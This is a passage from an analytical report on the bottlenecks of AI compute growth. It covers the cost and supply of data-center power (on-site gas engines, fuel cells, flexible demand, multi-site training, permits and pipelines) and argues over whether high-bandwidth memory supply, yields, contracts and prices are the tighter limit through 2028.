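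Grid electricity is a larger cost over several years. With cooling and losses, a GB200 rack needs 196 kilowatts at full load. At an average of 70% of that, it uses about 1.2 gigawatt-hours a year. US electricity prices since 2000 have ranged from roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation, according to Ostrovsky's chart, and large users usually pay less. At those prices, five years of electricity would cost $0.9 to $1.2 million per rack, compared with $3 million for the rack and $1.7 million for its share of the building. Power would then be 16–20% of the total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call power's share of total cost "mostly insignificant", which is too strong at these prices. Still, a 50% rise in electricity prices would add only 8–10% to the five-year total.

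### What a buyer will pay for speed

Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* points out that data center owners will pay more for power than most customers because their capital costs are so high. If a $3 million rack loses its value evenly over five years, it loses $50,000 a month, even when it is switched off. The off-grid plant for one rack costs about $730,000. Even without counting revenue, a company with idle racks could therefore pay double for the plant and break even if this got them running 15 months sooner.

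Holbrook and colleagues say that selling model output through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses, can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year at gross margins above 90%, enough to pay for the power plant in 20 days. This must be a best-case figure, because if AI companies earned that much on all of the roughly 30 GW that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025, they would take in $3 trillion a year. At a tenth of that rate, the plant would pay for itself in about 200 days, though the same revenue would also have to pay for the chips.

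Purchases support the claim that buyers want speed. Mural, Pherwani and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* that some companies have installed many small, inefficient gas generators because they couldn't get power any other way. Holbrook and colleagues describe a resale market for turbine delivery slots. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed factory price, or 46% with all costs included, for much earlier delivery.

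People who accept all this can still regard electricity as the limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from a Washington think tank, treats the speed of getting power as the central issue and calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on US computing capacity. The disagreement is over whether spending adds to the power supply or only reallocates it. The country gets no extra turbine when one developer sells another its turbine slot, and a developer that outbids a utility gains power for AI that other customers would have had. Total supply grows only if manufacturers build more equipment or the grid serves more load with existing equipment.

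### Gas plants beside the data center

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a data center gets from generators on its own side of the utility's meter. Some of these sites have no grid connection, while others have a limited one. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might have 1,200 MW of generators and permission to import 250 MW from the grid. If all its generators failed, it would have to cut its load by at least 750 MW or find that much power elsewhere. Many developers plan to run on their own generators for a few years, then keep them as backup once the utility connects the site.

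Developers first chose turbines, ranging from tens of megawatts to about 400 MW each. Utilities want them too, and manufacturers' first open slots are now after 2030, so developers have turned to reciprocating engines, which work like large truck or ship engines and produce 0.5 to 20 MW each. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts in 2025, and 22 a year later. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its yearly output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Epoch's position depends on new supply like this, because reselling turbine slots doesn't add any.

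Plans have also grown faster than Epoch expected. In October 2025 its researchers knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. By September 2026 OpenAI was about to start a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, powered by more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Google had ordered 930 MW of off-grid turbines for one campus, and Microsoft had signed for over 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity so far that year.

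An off-grid site has to provide its own reliability, which operators measure in "nines". Two nines means 99% uptime, or about 88 hours of outage a year, and five nines means 99.999%. Five nines would require so many spare generators that an on-site plant would be prohibitively expensive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that AI companies now accept lower reliability, and that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for two nines and have no backup generators.

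Sudden changes in load are harder to deal with. At xAI's Colossus 1, demand from the GPUs jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

SemiAnalysis expects all this to add up to more than 40 GW behind the meter at US data centers by 2028. From then on, it expects well over half of each year's new data centers to run on such power. Tim Hade of Voltus has called the projection unrealistic. Both have a commercial interest in the question. SemiAnalysis sells the energy model behind the projection and covers the equipment makers that would benefit. Voltus pays electricity users to use less when the grid is short of power and sells that flexibility, so it gains if data centers stay on the grid.

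Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect about 3 GW of IT capacity to be running behind the meter by the end of 2026, so reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 3.7 times a year. They count 75 GW of binding equipment orders, but a site can need much more generating capacity than IT capacity. The Shackelford campus has at least 1.5 GW of generators per gigawatt of IT capacity, and Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 1.9. If the 40 GW is also IT capacity, it would need 61 to 75 GW of generators at those ratios. Suppliers would have to deliver most or all of today's orders, and developers would have to get the equipment running, by the end of 2028. A total of 15 or 20 GW by then seems easier to defend, and would still be a very large addition.

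### Fuel cells, solar and batteries

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of a flame, so it emits far less of the pollutants that hold up air permits. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, 3.8 GW by SemiAnalysis's count. Nebius, a cloud company, dropped its plan for combustion generators at a New Jersey site and signed a ten-year agreement for power from 328 MW of Bloom cells, citing speed and easier permits. A proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its air permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Holbrook and colleagues found the filing and warn that such a permit proves little, because a developer can get one without a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

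Fuel cells respond slowly to changes in load, so they need supercapacitors, which store and release energy very quickly, to cover the gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with a precedent of 58 MW.

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or combustion permit, but they do need a lot of equipment. Suppose panels at a sunny site average a quarter of their rated output over the year. A steady 1 GW load would then need 4 GW of panels, plus about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours of weak sun or darkness. Several cloudy days would require more batteries or a backup gas plant. If the system cost three times as much as a gas plant, it would raise the cost of a data center by about a quarter. A company might pay that to start a year sooner, but power would no longer be a minor expense.

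An off-grid site powered entirely by solar panels, batteries or fuel cells might also fail to isolate its own short circuits. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breaker that isolates the fault. Solar panels, batteries and fuel cells connect through power electronics and deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current. The cloud company Crusoe is working on such an off-grid site with Redwood. Google builds solar and batteries on a very large scale but keeps those sites on the grid.

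### Cutting draw at the peak

Using the grid's spare capacity takes far less new equipment than building a power plant. In 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load American grids could serve without new plants if the new users cut back when demand was near its peak.

In an invented example, a grid can serve 100 GW. Existing customers use more than 90 GW in only 30 hours a year, and they average 95 GW in those hours. A new 10 GW load can run at full power for the rest of the year. During those 30 hours it has to cut its draw by 5 GW on average, for a total of 150 GWh, or 0.17% of the energy it would otherwise use in a year.

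Across the United States, the Duke researchers found room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 88 hours at three-quarters of normal draw. Doubling the cut to 0.5% increased the room by only about a third, to nearly 100 GW, Mother Jones (2025) reported. Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade.

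The operator loses only about 0.25% of its computing output this way, but the cut conflicts with the usual contracts. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives the most common reliability class for data centers as 99.982% uptime, or 1.6 hours of downtime a year. A site designed for 99% uptime has room for a 22-hour cut, and batteries could cover part of it at other sites. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* says AI services might run slower on the hottest days and considers that a well worthwhile tradeoff.

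Ostrovsky is more cautious, noting that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The rules are part of the difficulty. Planners size a connection as if everything will draw power at once, and CSIS's *Power Access for AI* finds no framework that rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Developers who could be flexible go off-grid instead. Texas regulators have begun to make exceptions. In May 2026 they approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When the grid operator requests it, the data center must cut its draw or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

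The 76 GW is also a national total for the load that power plants could serve. It doesn't show whether the wires and transformers near a given site could carry that load, so a flexible data center may still have to wait for that equipment.

### One training run at 23 sites

If trends continue, the largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than any American power plant can supply. Epoch's October 2025 report describes how a company could spread such a run over 23 sites, from Illinois to Pennsylvania to Georgia. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber would connect them. The run would proceed in short steps:

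1. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of a large batch of text, in proportion to its computing power.
2. From its part, the site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every weight.
3. The sites pass pieces of their gradients around the ring in both directions and add them up, until every site has the total.
4. Every site makes the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

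Epoch checked whether the exchange would slow training. It assumed a model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens of text in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes about 1.8 million steps, each of which can take at most 4.8 seconds if training is to finish in 100 days. At 16 bits per weight, a gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). A link that carries 6 petabits a second sends it in 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time through the fiber adds 24 milliseconds. The exchange therefore lengthens each step by less than 5%, and the whole run by less than five days, even if computing stops during the exchange. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, the same exchange would take 32 hours per step.

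Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimates the network would cost only $410 million ($290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches). The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion.

The batch size is the least certain number here, because Epoch extrapolated it from much smaller training runs. Above a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves the gradient. If that limit were a quarter of Epoch's figure, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the exchange would add 18% to that. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds of travel time. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites, because each can generate attempts separately.

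Companies have split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings close together, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get one, because long links add engineering work and points of failure.

The method avoids having to find 10 GW in one place, but it still needs 10 GW in total. The plant with the most spare capacity on Epoch's list, in Maryland, produces only 2% of its potential output because it runs only when demand on the grid peaks. A data center that relied on it would have to stop during those hours. Epoch uses these plants as a rough guide to where power might be available and doesn't expect most of them to be ready to supply as much as their spare capacity suggests.

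### Backlogs, air permits and gas

Developers have used engines to get around the turbine backlog, but that may not work for much longer. *The Great Power Up*, by Foley & Lardner, a law firm with energy clients, describes the engine market as extremely tight too. Every on-site plant also needs transformers and switchgear, which data centers and utilities are already competing for. Labor is another limit. SemiAnalysis expects data center construction to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Large turbine plants need boilermakers, and the country has about 10,200 of them. Engine plants need electricians, who are also needed at the data centers next door.

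Air permits are the clearest case where money alone doesn't help. A typical gas plant needs a full federal-style review if it would emit at least 250 tons of any one regulated pollutant by running all year. The review includes air modeling and public comment, and can add years. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour for well-controlled generators. At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt campus is far over the threshold. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the threshold is 25 tons, or about 26 MW.

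Developers have tried to stay under the limit on paper. In November 2025, Project Jupiter's developers applied for permits for two separate gas plants on one campus. They asked for a yearly cap of 248.9 tons at one plant, although its equipment could emit 521. New Mexico's regulators considered limits that close to the threshold unenforceable, and the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, with expected emissions of about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court halted the fuel-cell permit process, and in September it refused to let the process resume.

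Other states are more accommodating. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in Memphis just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court. Developers can usually find a state that will approve their plans, but this concentrates projects in a few places and exposes them to disruptions such as the eight-week halt to air permits in Texas in the autumn of 2026.

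Permits could also limit the use of the idle gas plants Epoch lists. Some plants avoid a full permit review by accepting a legal cap on their running hours. Any listed plant with such a cap would need that review before it could serve a data center all year.

The United States has plenty of gas. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that AI would require US gas production to rise by 10–20%, and that new export terminals would add about the same amount of demand. It describes this as technically possible and identifies institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. For scale, one supply contract in Texas provides 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, the 75 GW now on order would burn 15 billion cubic feet a day, compared with US production of somewhat more than 100 billion.

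Getting the gas to the site is harder. In Texas, a developer can build its own pipeline with approval from a single state agency, apart from federal permits for water crossings. Elsewhere, a pipeline can delay a project that has everything else it needs. The pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus to which OpenAI has already committed tens of billions of dollars, was due in service on August 15, 2026, but had no approved route on that date. Its builder now expects to have it in service in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028.

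## The case that high-bandwidth memory is the limit

A data center campus with fuel, permits and generators still needs chips, and every new chip needs newly made memory. At the end of September 2026, Micron's chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, called memory "the chief constraint in AI", ahead of logic chips and power, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Micron sells memory, so his remark is weak evidence by itself. The argument for it is that HBM uses several times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and new capacity takes years to build.

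### From wafer to stack

Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels on the motherboard. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, AMD began work in the mid-2000s that led to HBM, which stacks memory right next to the processor. The short distance leaves room for far more wires. A single stack of HBM4, which entered mass production in 2026, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for a module of DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs.

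Making a stack and attaching it takes four main steps:

1. A fab prints DRAM dies on a wafer and etches thousands of tiny vertical holes, which it fills with metal. These through-silicon vias will carry signals between the layers.
2. Machines grind the back of the wafer until it is a few hundredths of a millimeter thick. This exposes the lower ends of the vias and keeps the finished stack low enough to fit beside the processor.
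3. The maker tests the dies, cuts them apart and bonds 8 or 12 of them on top of one another. At the bottom of the stack is a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor.
4. The maker tests the finished stack and ships it. TSMC or another packager then mounts it next to the logic die on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring.

The third step depends on a few toolmakers. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025), an article by SemiAnalysis, describes a dispute in which one of them, Hanmi, stopped servicing SK hynix's machines until SK hynix placated it with a small order. Micron and Samsung could not have replaced SK hynix's output quickly, so a longer dispute would have threatened the overall supply of AI chips.

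### Taller stacks and lower yields

A stack works only if every layer in it works. If each layer survives manufacture and bonding with probability y, the share of good stacks with n layers is

Y = y^n

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

The first row follows an example in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, which gives a slightly lower yield of 87% for 12 layers. The other rows are hypothetical, but they show how much a small loss per layer matters in a tall stack. When a stack fails, its good dies are lost too. At a 97% yield per layer, a maker uses 10.2 dies for each good 8-layer stack and 17.3 for each good 12-layer stack. The 12-layer stack therefore uses 69% more dies to provide 50% more memory.

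HBM makers keep their actual yields secret. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that yields were well below what memory companies were used to, that Samsung's were the worst of the three makers, and that Samsung's yield losses pushed prices up by tightening the supply of DRAM wafers. SK hynix told analysts in October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised the target, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects stacks of 16 or more layers to need hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly instead of with solder, and this change may lower yields again.

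### What a bit of HBM costs in wafers

HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). *From Latency to Reaction*, by SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment makers, gives a ratio of more than three. Bhatia gives the same ratio in remarks summarized by S&P Global (2026) and adds that it rises with each generation.

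A ratio like this is the product of several losses. In a hypothetical example, the vias and the much wider interface double the die area per bit. Only 85% of the HBM dies pass their tests, against 95% of DDR5 dies, and 69% of the 12-layer stacks work. A good bit of HBM then takes about 3.2 times the wafer area of a good bit of DDR5 (2 × (95/85) × (1/0.69)).

HBM and ordinary memory are both made on DRAM wafers, so makers can raise HBM output for a year or two by taking wafers from ordinary memory. Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers, 20 of them for HBM, and its capacity grows by 10% a year. To double HBM output in the first year, the industry must cut the wafers for everything else from 80 to 70. Doubling HBM output again in the second year would leave only 41. A third doubling would require 160 wafers, but the industry would have only 133.

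The real industry may be partway along this path. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centers will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Much of that is ordinary server memory and storage, which AI data centers also need, so memory makers can't convert all of it to HBM.

Memory makers have also had a reason not to make more HBM. If HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, it must sell for three to four times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, sold for about $1.50 per gigabit in 2026, so DDR5 would match its revenue per wafer at 38 to 50 cents per gigabit. TrendForce, a market research firm, calculates that server DDR5 passed HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, 2026).

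This complicates the claim that HBM is the limit. In 2026 a buyer willing to pay more could in principle have led makers to switch wafers from DDR5 to HBM, up to the capacity of their stacking lines. The industry-wide shortage is of DRAM wafer capacity, and HBM uses more of that capacity per bit than any other DRAM product.

### Why more money brings little memory before 2029

The three makers of HBM also produce over 90% of the world's DRAM. SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to data from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), though the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Because there are so few makers, a delay or low yield at one company affects everybody.

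A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS. The slowest part is the clean room, the dust-free hall that houses the machines. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron cited long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure as obstacles. Power plants face some of the same obstacles.

Memory makers used to get much of their growth without new buildings, by shrinking the memory cells so that each wafer held more bits. Micron says that each new process now adds less, so growth depends more on floor space. Samsung expects the dies in the next two generations of HBM, HBM4E and HBM5, to be larger and to need many more metal layers, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026). If a die grows by 20%, a wafer holds about 17% fewer of them, and each extra metal layer keeps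 the wafer in the factory longer, so making the same number of dies takes more factory space.

Micron expects its next two sites, in Idaho and in Tongluo, Taiwan, to start in mid-2027. A second Idaho fab and one in Japan should follow in mid-2028, and each will ramp up gradually, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. Micron is raising its spending for fiscal 2027, but most of the increase is for construction that will mainly add clean-room space from late 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Samsung doubts that the industry's extra investment in 2027 will add much to output in 2028.

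Micron therefore expects overall supply to grow by only a little over 20% a year in both 2027 and 2028. SK hynix said on a conference call that it expects DRAM supply to grow by around 25% in 2027. Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, forecast on the call that cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% that year and that the power capacity they have secured would more than double (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

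If Kim is right, secured power is growing about four times as fast as DRAM. This is the most direct comparison of the two inputs that any maker has offered, and it supports the case that memory is the limit. But secured power is not necessarily in operation, as the Texas queue shows, and HBM can grow faster than DRAM overall as long as makers keep moving wafers to it. Kim's employer also benefits if customers believe him.

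Memory makers are expanding slowly partly by choice. SK hynix is building the frames of its new fabs early, but it plans to open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand warrants. These companies have been through several gluts and want to avoid another.

### More memory per chip, fewer chips

In the formula N = min(P/p, M/m, W/w), m is the memory one chip needs, and designers have raised it with almost every product. The table combines Nvidia's published specifications with a hypothetical supply of 1 billion gigabytes of HBM. The last column is based only on 16-bit arithmetic speed, by which a B200 or B300 equals about 2.3 H100s.

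| Chip | Launched | HBM per chip | Chips from the supply | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 7.1 million | 7.1 million |
| B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 5.2 million | 11.8 million |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 3.5 million | 7.9 million |

With the same amount of high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers can make 72% fewer B300s than H100s, but in total those B300s can do only 37% less arithmetic. The loss is smaller still for inference, because a chip with more and faster memory can serve more people at once. An H200, for example, can serve more people than an H100, though it does arithmetic no faster.

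Nvidia planned its 2026 chip, Rubin, with 288 GB as well. The package that TSMC plans for 2028 would hold 720 GB if it had 20 stacks of 36 GB each, and 1 billion gigabytes would be enough for only 1.4 million such packages.

UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) reports a TrendForce finding that the shortage has led several chip designers to consider 8-layer stacks for 2027 instead of the 12-layer stacks they had planned. With 3 GB dies, a chip with eight stacks would carry 192 GB instead of 288 GB, and the same number of dies would supply 50% more chips. At 97% yield per layer, the gain would rise to 69% because shorter stacks fail less often.

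TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM to cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because every stack needs a base die whatever its height. Shorter stacks may also save less wafer area than the drop in layers suggests. SK hynix expects some customers to move from 12 layers of HBM4 to 8 layers of HBM4E, whose dies hold more. If each die held 4 GB instead of 3, the stack would hold 32 GB instead of 36. It would use a third fewer dies, but they would be larger, so the saving in wafer area would be less than a third, before accounting for yields.

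### Epoch's estimate for 2025

The best independent evidence that memory or packaging limited AI chip production is Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. To calculate these shares, Epoch estimated the supply of each input and shifted the dates to match production. For chips shipped in 2025, it counted HBM supply from roughly November 2024 to November 2025.

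| Input | Estimated supply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue from its 3–5 nanometer processes, divided by estimated wafer prices and scaled up for other makers |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Micron's figures for the world market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Outside estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year, with steady growth assumed in between |

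Epoch then worked out how much the four designers used. It estimated the number of chips each had sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and for Nvidia and AMD it added the growth in their inventories. It multiplied these numbers by what each type of chip needs, allowing for dies and packages that fail. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gave each a range, repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, and reported the median share with a 90% interval.

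The logic share is about 400,000 of more than 3 million wafers, or 12%. Only enormous errors in chip prices or die sizes could bring that share close to 90%, so the contrast between logic and the other two inputs is robust.

The HBM share is less certain than the logic share because Epoch measured it in dollars. If the four designers used 2 billion gigabytes, they would have spent $28 billion, or 89% of the market, at $14 per gigabyte, but $24 billion, or 76%, at $12. The market total comes from Micron, which has an interest in reporting a large market. Epoch also left out any stocks of memory and unfinished chips at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates what those two took.

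These shares support Epoch's conclusion that logic was not the main bottleneck of 2025. AI companies were already buying nearly all the finished HBM and CoWoS capacity, but they could still have outbid phone makers for logic wafers. The case for a memory bottleneck is weaker for the DRAM wafers used to make HBM, because a large part of the DRAM supply went to phones and PCs in 2025. AI companies could therefore have bought some more DRAM wafers too, though turning them into HBM would have required more vias and more bonding machines.

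The shares of world supply also can't show whether HBM or packaging is the tighter limit. In the invented example of a company with 64,000 stacks and 600 packaging wafers, there is enough memory for 8,000 chips and enough packaging for 9,000. If the company and its rivals bought the world's entire supply of both, both shares would be 100%, but only memory would limit the number of chips.

### Memory or packaging?

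Growth rates for 2025 don't settle it either. In the figures Epoch used, the HBM market grew 94% in dollars, and the midpoint of the estimates for CoWoS capacity rose 87% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025.

The move to shorter stacks is stronger evidence that memory is the limit. An 8-layer stack takes up as much room on the interposer as a 12-layer stack, so if packaging were the limit, switching to 8 layers would reduce the memory on each chip without increasing the number of chips. SK hynix says its customers are switching because HBM is scarce and they want more stacks, and so more accelerators, from the same total capacity. Press reports name Nvidia as one of these customers.

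This is good evidence that memory is a tighter limit than packaging for 2027. It isn't conclusive, because TrendForce also cites rising system cost as a motive, and designers might cut an expensive part even if it weren't scarce.

Shorter stacks could also make packaging the limit. In the invented example, switching to shorter stacks lets the company make 96,000 stacks from the dies that previously made 64,000, which is enough for 12,000 chips instead of 8,000. But packaging capacity is still 9,000 chips, so output rises by 12.5% instead of 50%. TSMC's promise of enough CoWoS capacity for its customers therefore matters more as designers use less memory per chip.

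TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) attributes the limit on HBM4 more to advanced packaging than to memory alone. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because TechInsights counts making the vias, thinning the dies and bonding the layers as packaging, although memory makers do this work themselves. A shortage of bonding machines at SK hynix would reduce M in the formula, and a shortage of CoWoS lines at TSMC would reduce W. The distinction may become even less clear, since Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory to be stacked directly on top of the processor in 2028 or 2029.

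### What the makers reported in autumn 2026

The three makers published their latest results between September 30 and October 29, 2026. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that Samsung expects a tight market through 2028 and has sold its entire HBM supply for 2027. According to 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026), Micron's Mehrotra told investors that he could not see when supply and demand would balance, and that customers had committed to over 75% of the company's 2027 output.

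| Maker | Shortage expected | HBM already sold | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Through 2030 | 2027 volumes and prices settled | 14 customers, over 50% of total capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | Through 2028 | All of 2027 | 10 customers, and talks with 10 more; target of 60–70% of capacity by 2030 |
| Micron | No end in sight | Most of 2027 | 26 agreements, some of them running to 2031 |

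SK hynix's 50% and Micron's 75% are shares of all the memory they make, including ordinary DRAM and flash storage. Samsung's 60–70% is a goal for the end of the decade. SK hynix also told analysts that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), but that claim includes volumes still under discussion. Signed contracts alone cover a little over half of two of those three years.

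The contracts are firmer than the memory industry's old one-year deals. SK hynix's typically run for five years, with a price that follows the market within an agreed range. Micron's include take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. Some of Micron's also set a minimum price, and Mehrotra says these minimums give the company higher margins than it earned at past peaks. Buyers who accept such terms must expect a long shortage or fear that they won't get enough memory during one.

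For the next two years, these agreements mostly determine who gets the memory. A company that signed early takes supply from one that didn't, just as a developer that reserves a turbine slot takes that slot from another developer. Over a longer period, the agreements can increase supply, because a memory maker with five years of contracted sales can commit to a new fab with less risk. Micron gives this as a reason for its additional construction.

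### Prices

Samsung has reportedly asked for $4 to $5 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, about three times the price of HBM3E. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects HBM4 contract prices of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit and a 121% rise in the average price of all HBM. Part of that increase comes from the shift to a newer and better product.

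A rack of 72 chips with 288 GB each contains about 166,000 gigabits of HBM. At $1.50 per gigabit, the memory costs about $250,000, and at $4.50 it costs about $750,000. The higher figure is close to the price of the off-grid power plant for a GB200 rack, and a quarter of the $3 million price of the rack itself. A company that can afford to overpay for generators can afford this too. However, an engine maker can deliver more engines within a year or two, while a memory maker that gets the money today won't have new clean rooms until late 2028.

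Memory prices also affect far more than HBM. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts DRAM and flash storage at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the companies' total capital spending rises by 50%. Out of every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go to everything other than memory, including logic chips, buildings, networks and power. In 2027, that amount would fall to $48 out of $150, a drop of about 9%.

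That is hard to reconcile with forecasts that data centers will grow faster than ever, and TrendForce may have overestimated how much the cloud companies will pay. If its estimate is even roughly right, memory would limit compute through its high price as well as through the number of stacks available.

### Sellers' claims and buyers' deposits

All three makers gain when customers and investors believe in a long shortage. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes that the suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026, so it sold its products for five times what they cost to make and sell. A margin that high is evidence of scarcity, though more of memory in general than of HBM.

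Investors reward forecasts of a longer shortage. SK hynix's shares rose by almost 11% on the day it predicted a shortage until 2030. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2% the next morning, which a Morningstar analyst attributed to the company's slightly less bullish view of how long the shortage would last. Samsung's date of 2028 and SK hynix's of 2030 may therefore differ partly because of what each company wanted its shareholders to hear. But even Samsung expects the shortage to last two more years.

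SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply, but that figure may overstate real demand, as grid connection queues can. A buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order double, and two cloud companies may both be requesting memory to serve the same AI developer.

Deposits are much better evidence of demand. Micron's customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly in cash, which is 21% of about $150 billion in contracted sales. Few companies would tie up that much money for memory they did not expect to use. By comparison, the $50,000 per megawatt that Texas requires from large power users is about 0.4% of the average cost of building a data center.

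Memory buyers could still be wrong about how much they can use. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix's shares had lost just over half their value between their mid-year peak and late October. Investors feared that AI spending would slow, partly because of bottlenecks in data center construction. In that case, buyers would have the memory they paid for but lack the data centers to use it.

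## The case that the memory shortage will ease

Memory makers have sold most of their 2027 HBM output, but past DRAM shortages have ended within a few years, usually in a glut. People who expect the same this time point to new factories, chips that do part of the work without HBM, and software that needs less memory per token.

A memory shortage can end because makers produce more memory, which raises M in the formula and lets more chips run. It can also end because buyers order less when they can't get power or financing for their data centers, which makes memory easier to get but doesn't increase the number of chips. Some forecasts of falling memory prices rest largely on weaker orders, which would mean that something else had started to limit AI.

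### How earlier shortages ended

Once a memory fab is running, its owner is better off making chips as long as they sell for more than the cash cost of production, even if the price never covers the cost of building the fab. Fabs that makers order during a shortage open years later, whatever demand is by then. *Memory Mania*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), describes four cycles of this kind.

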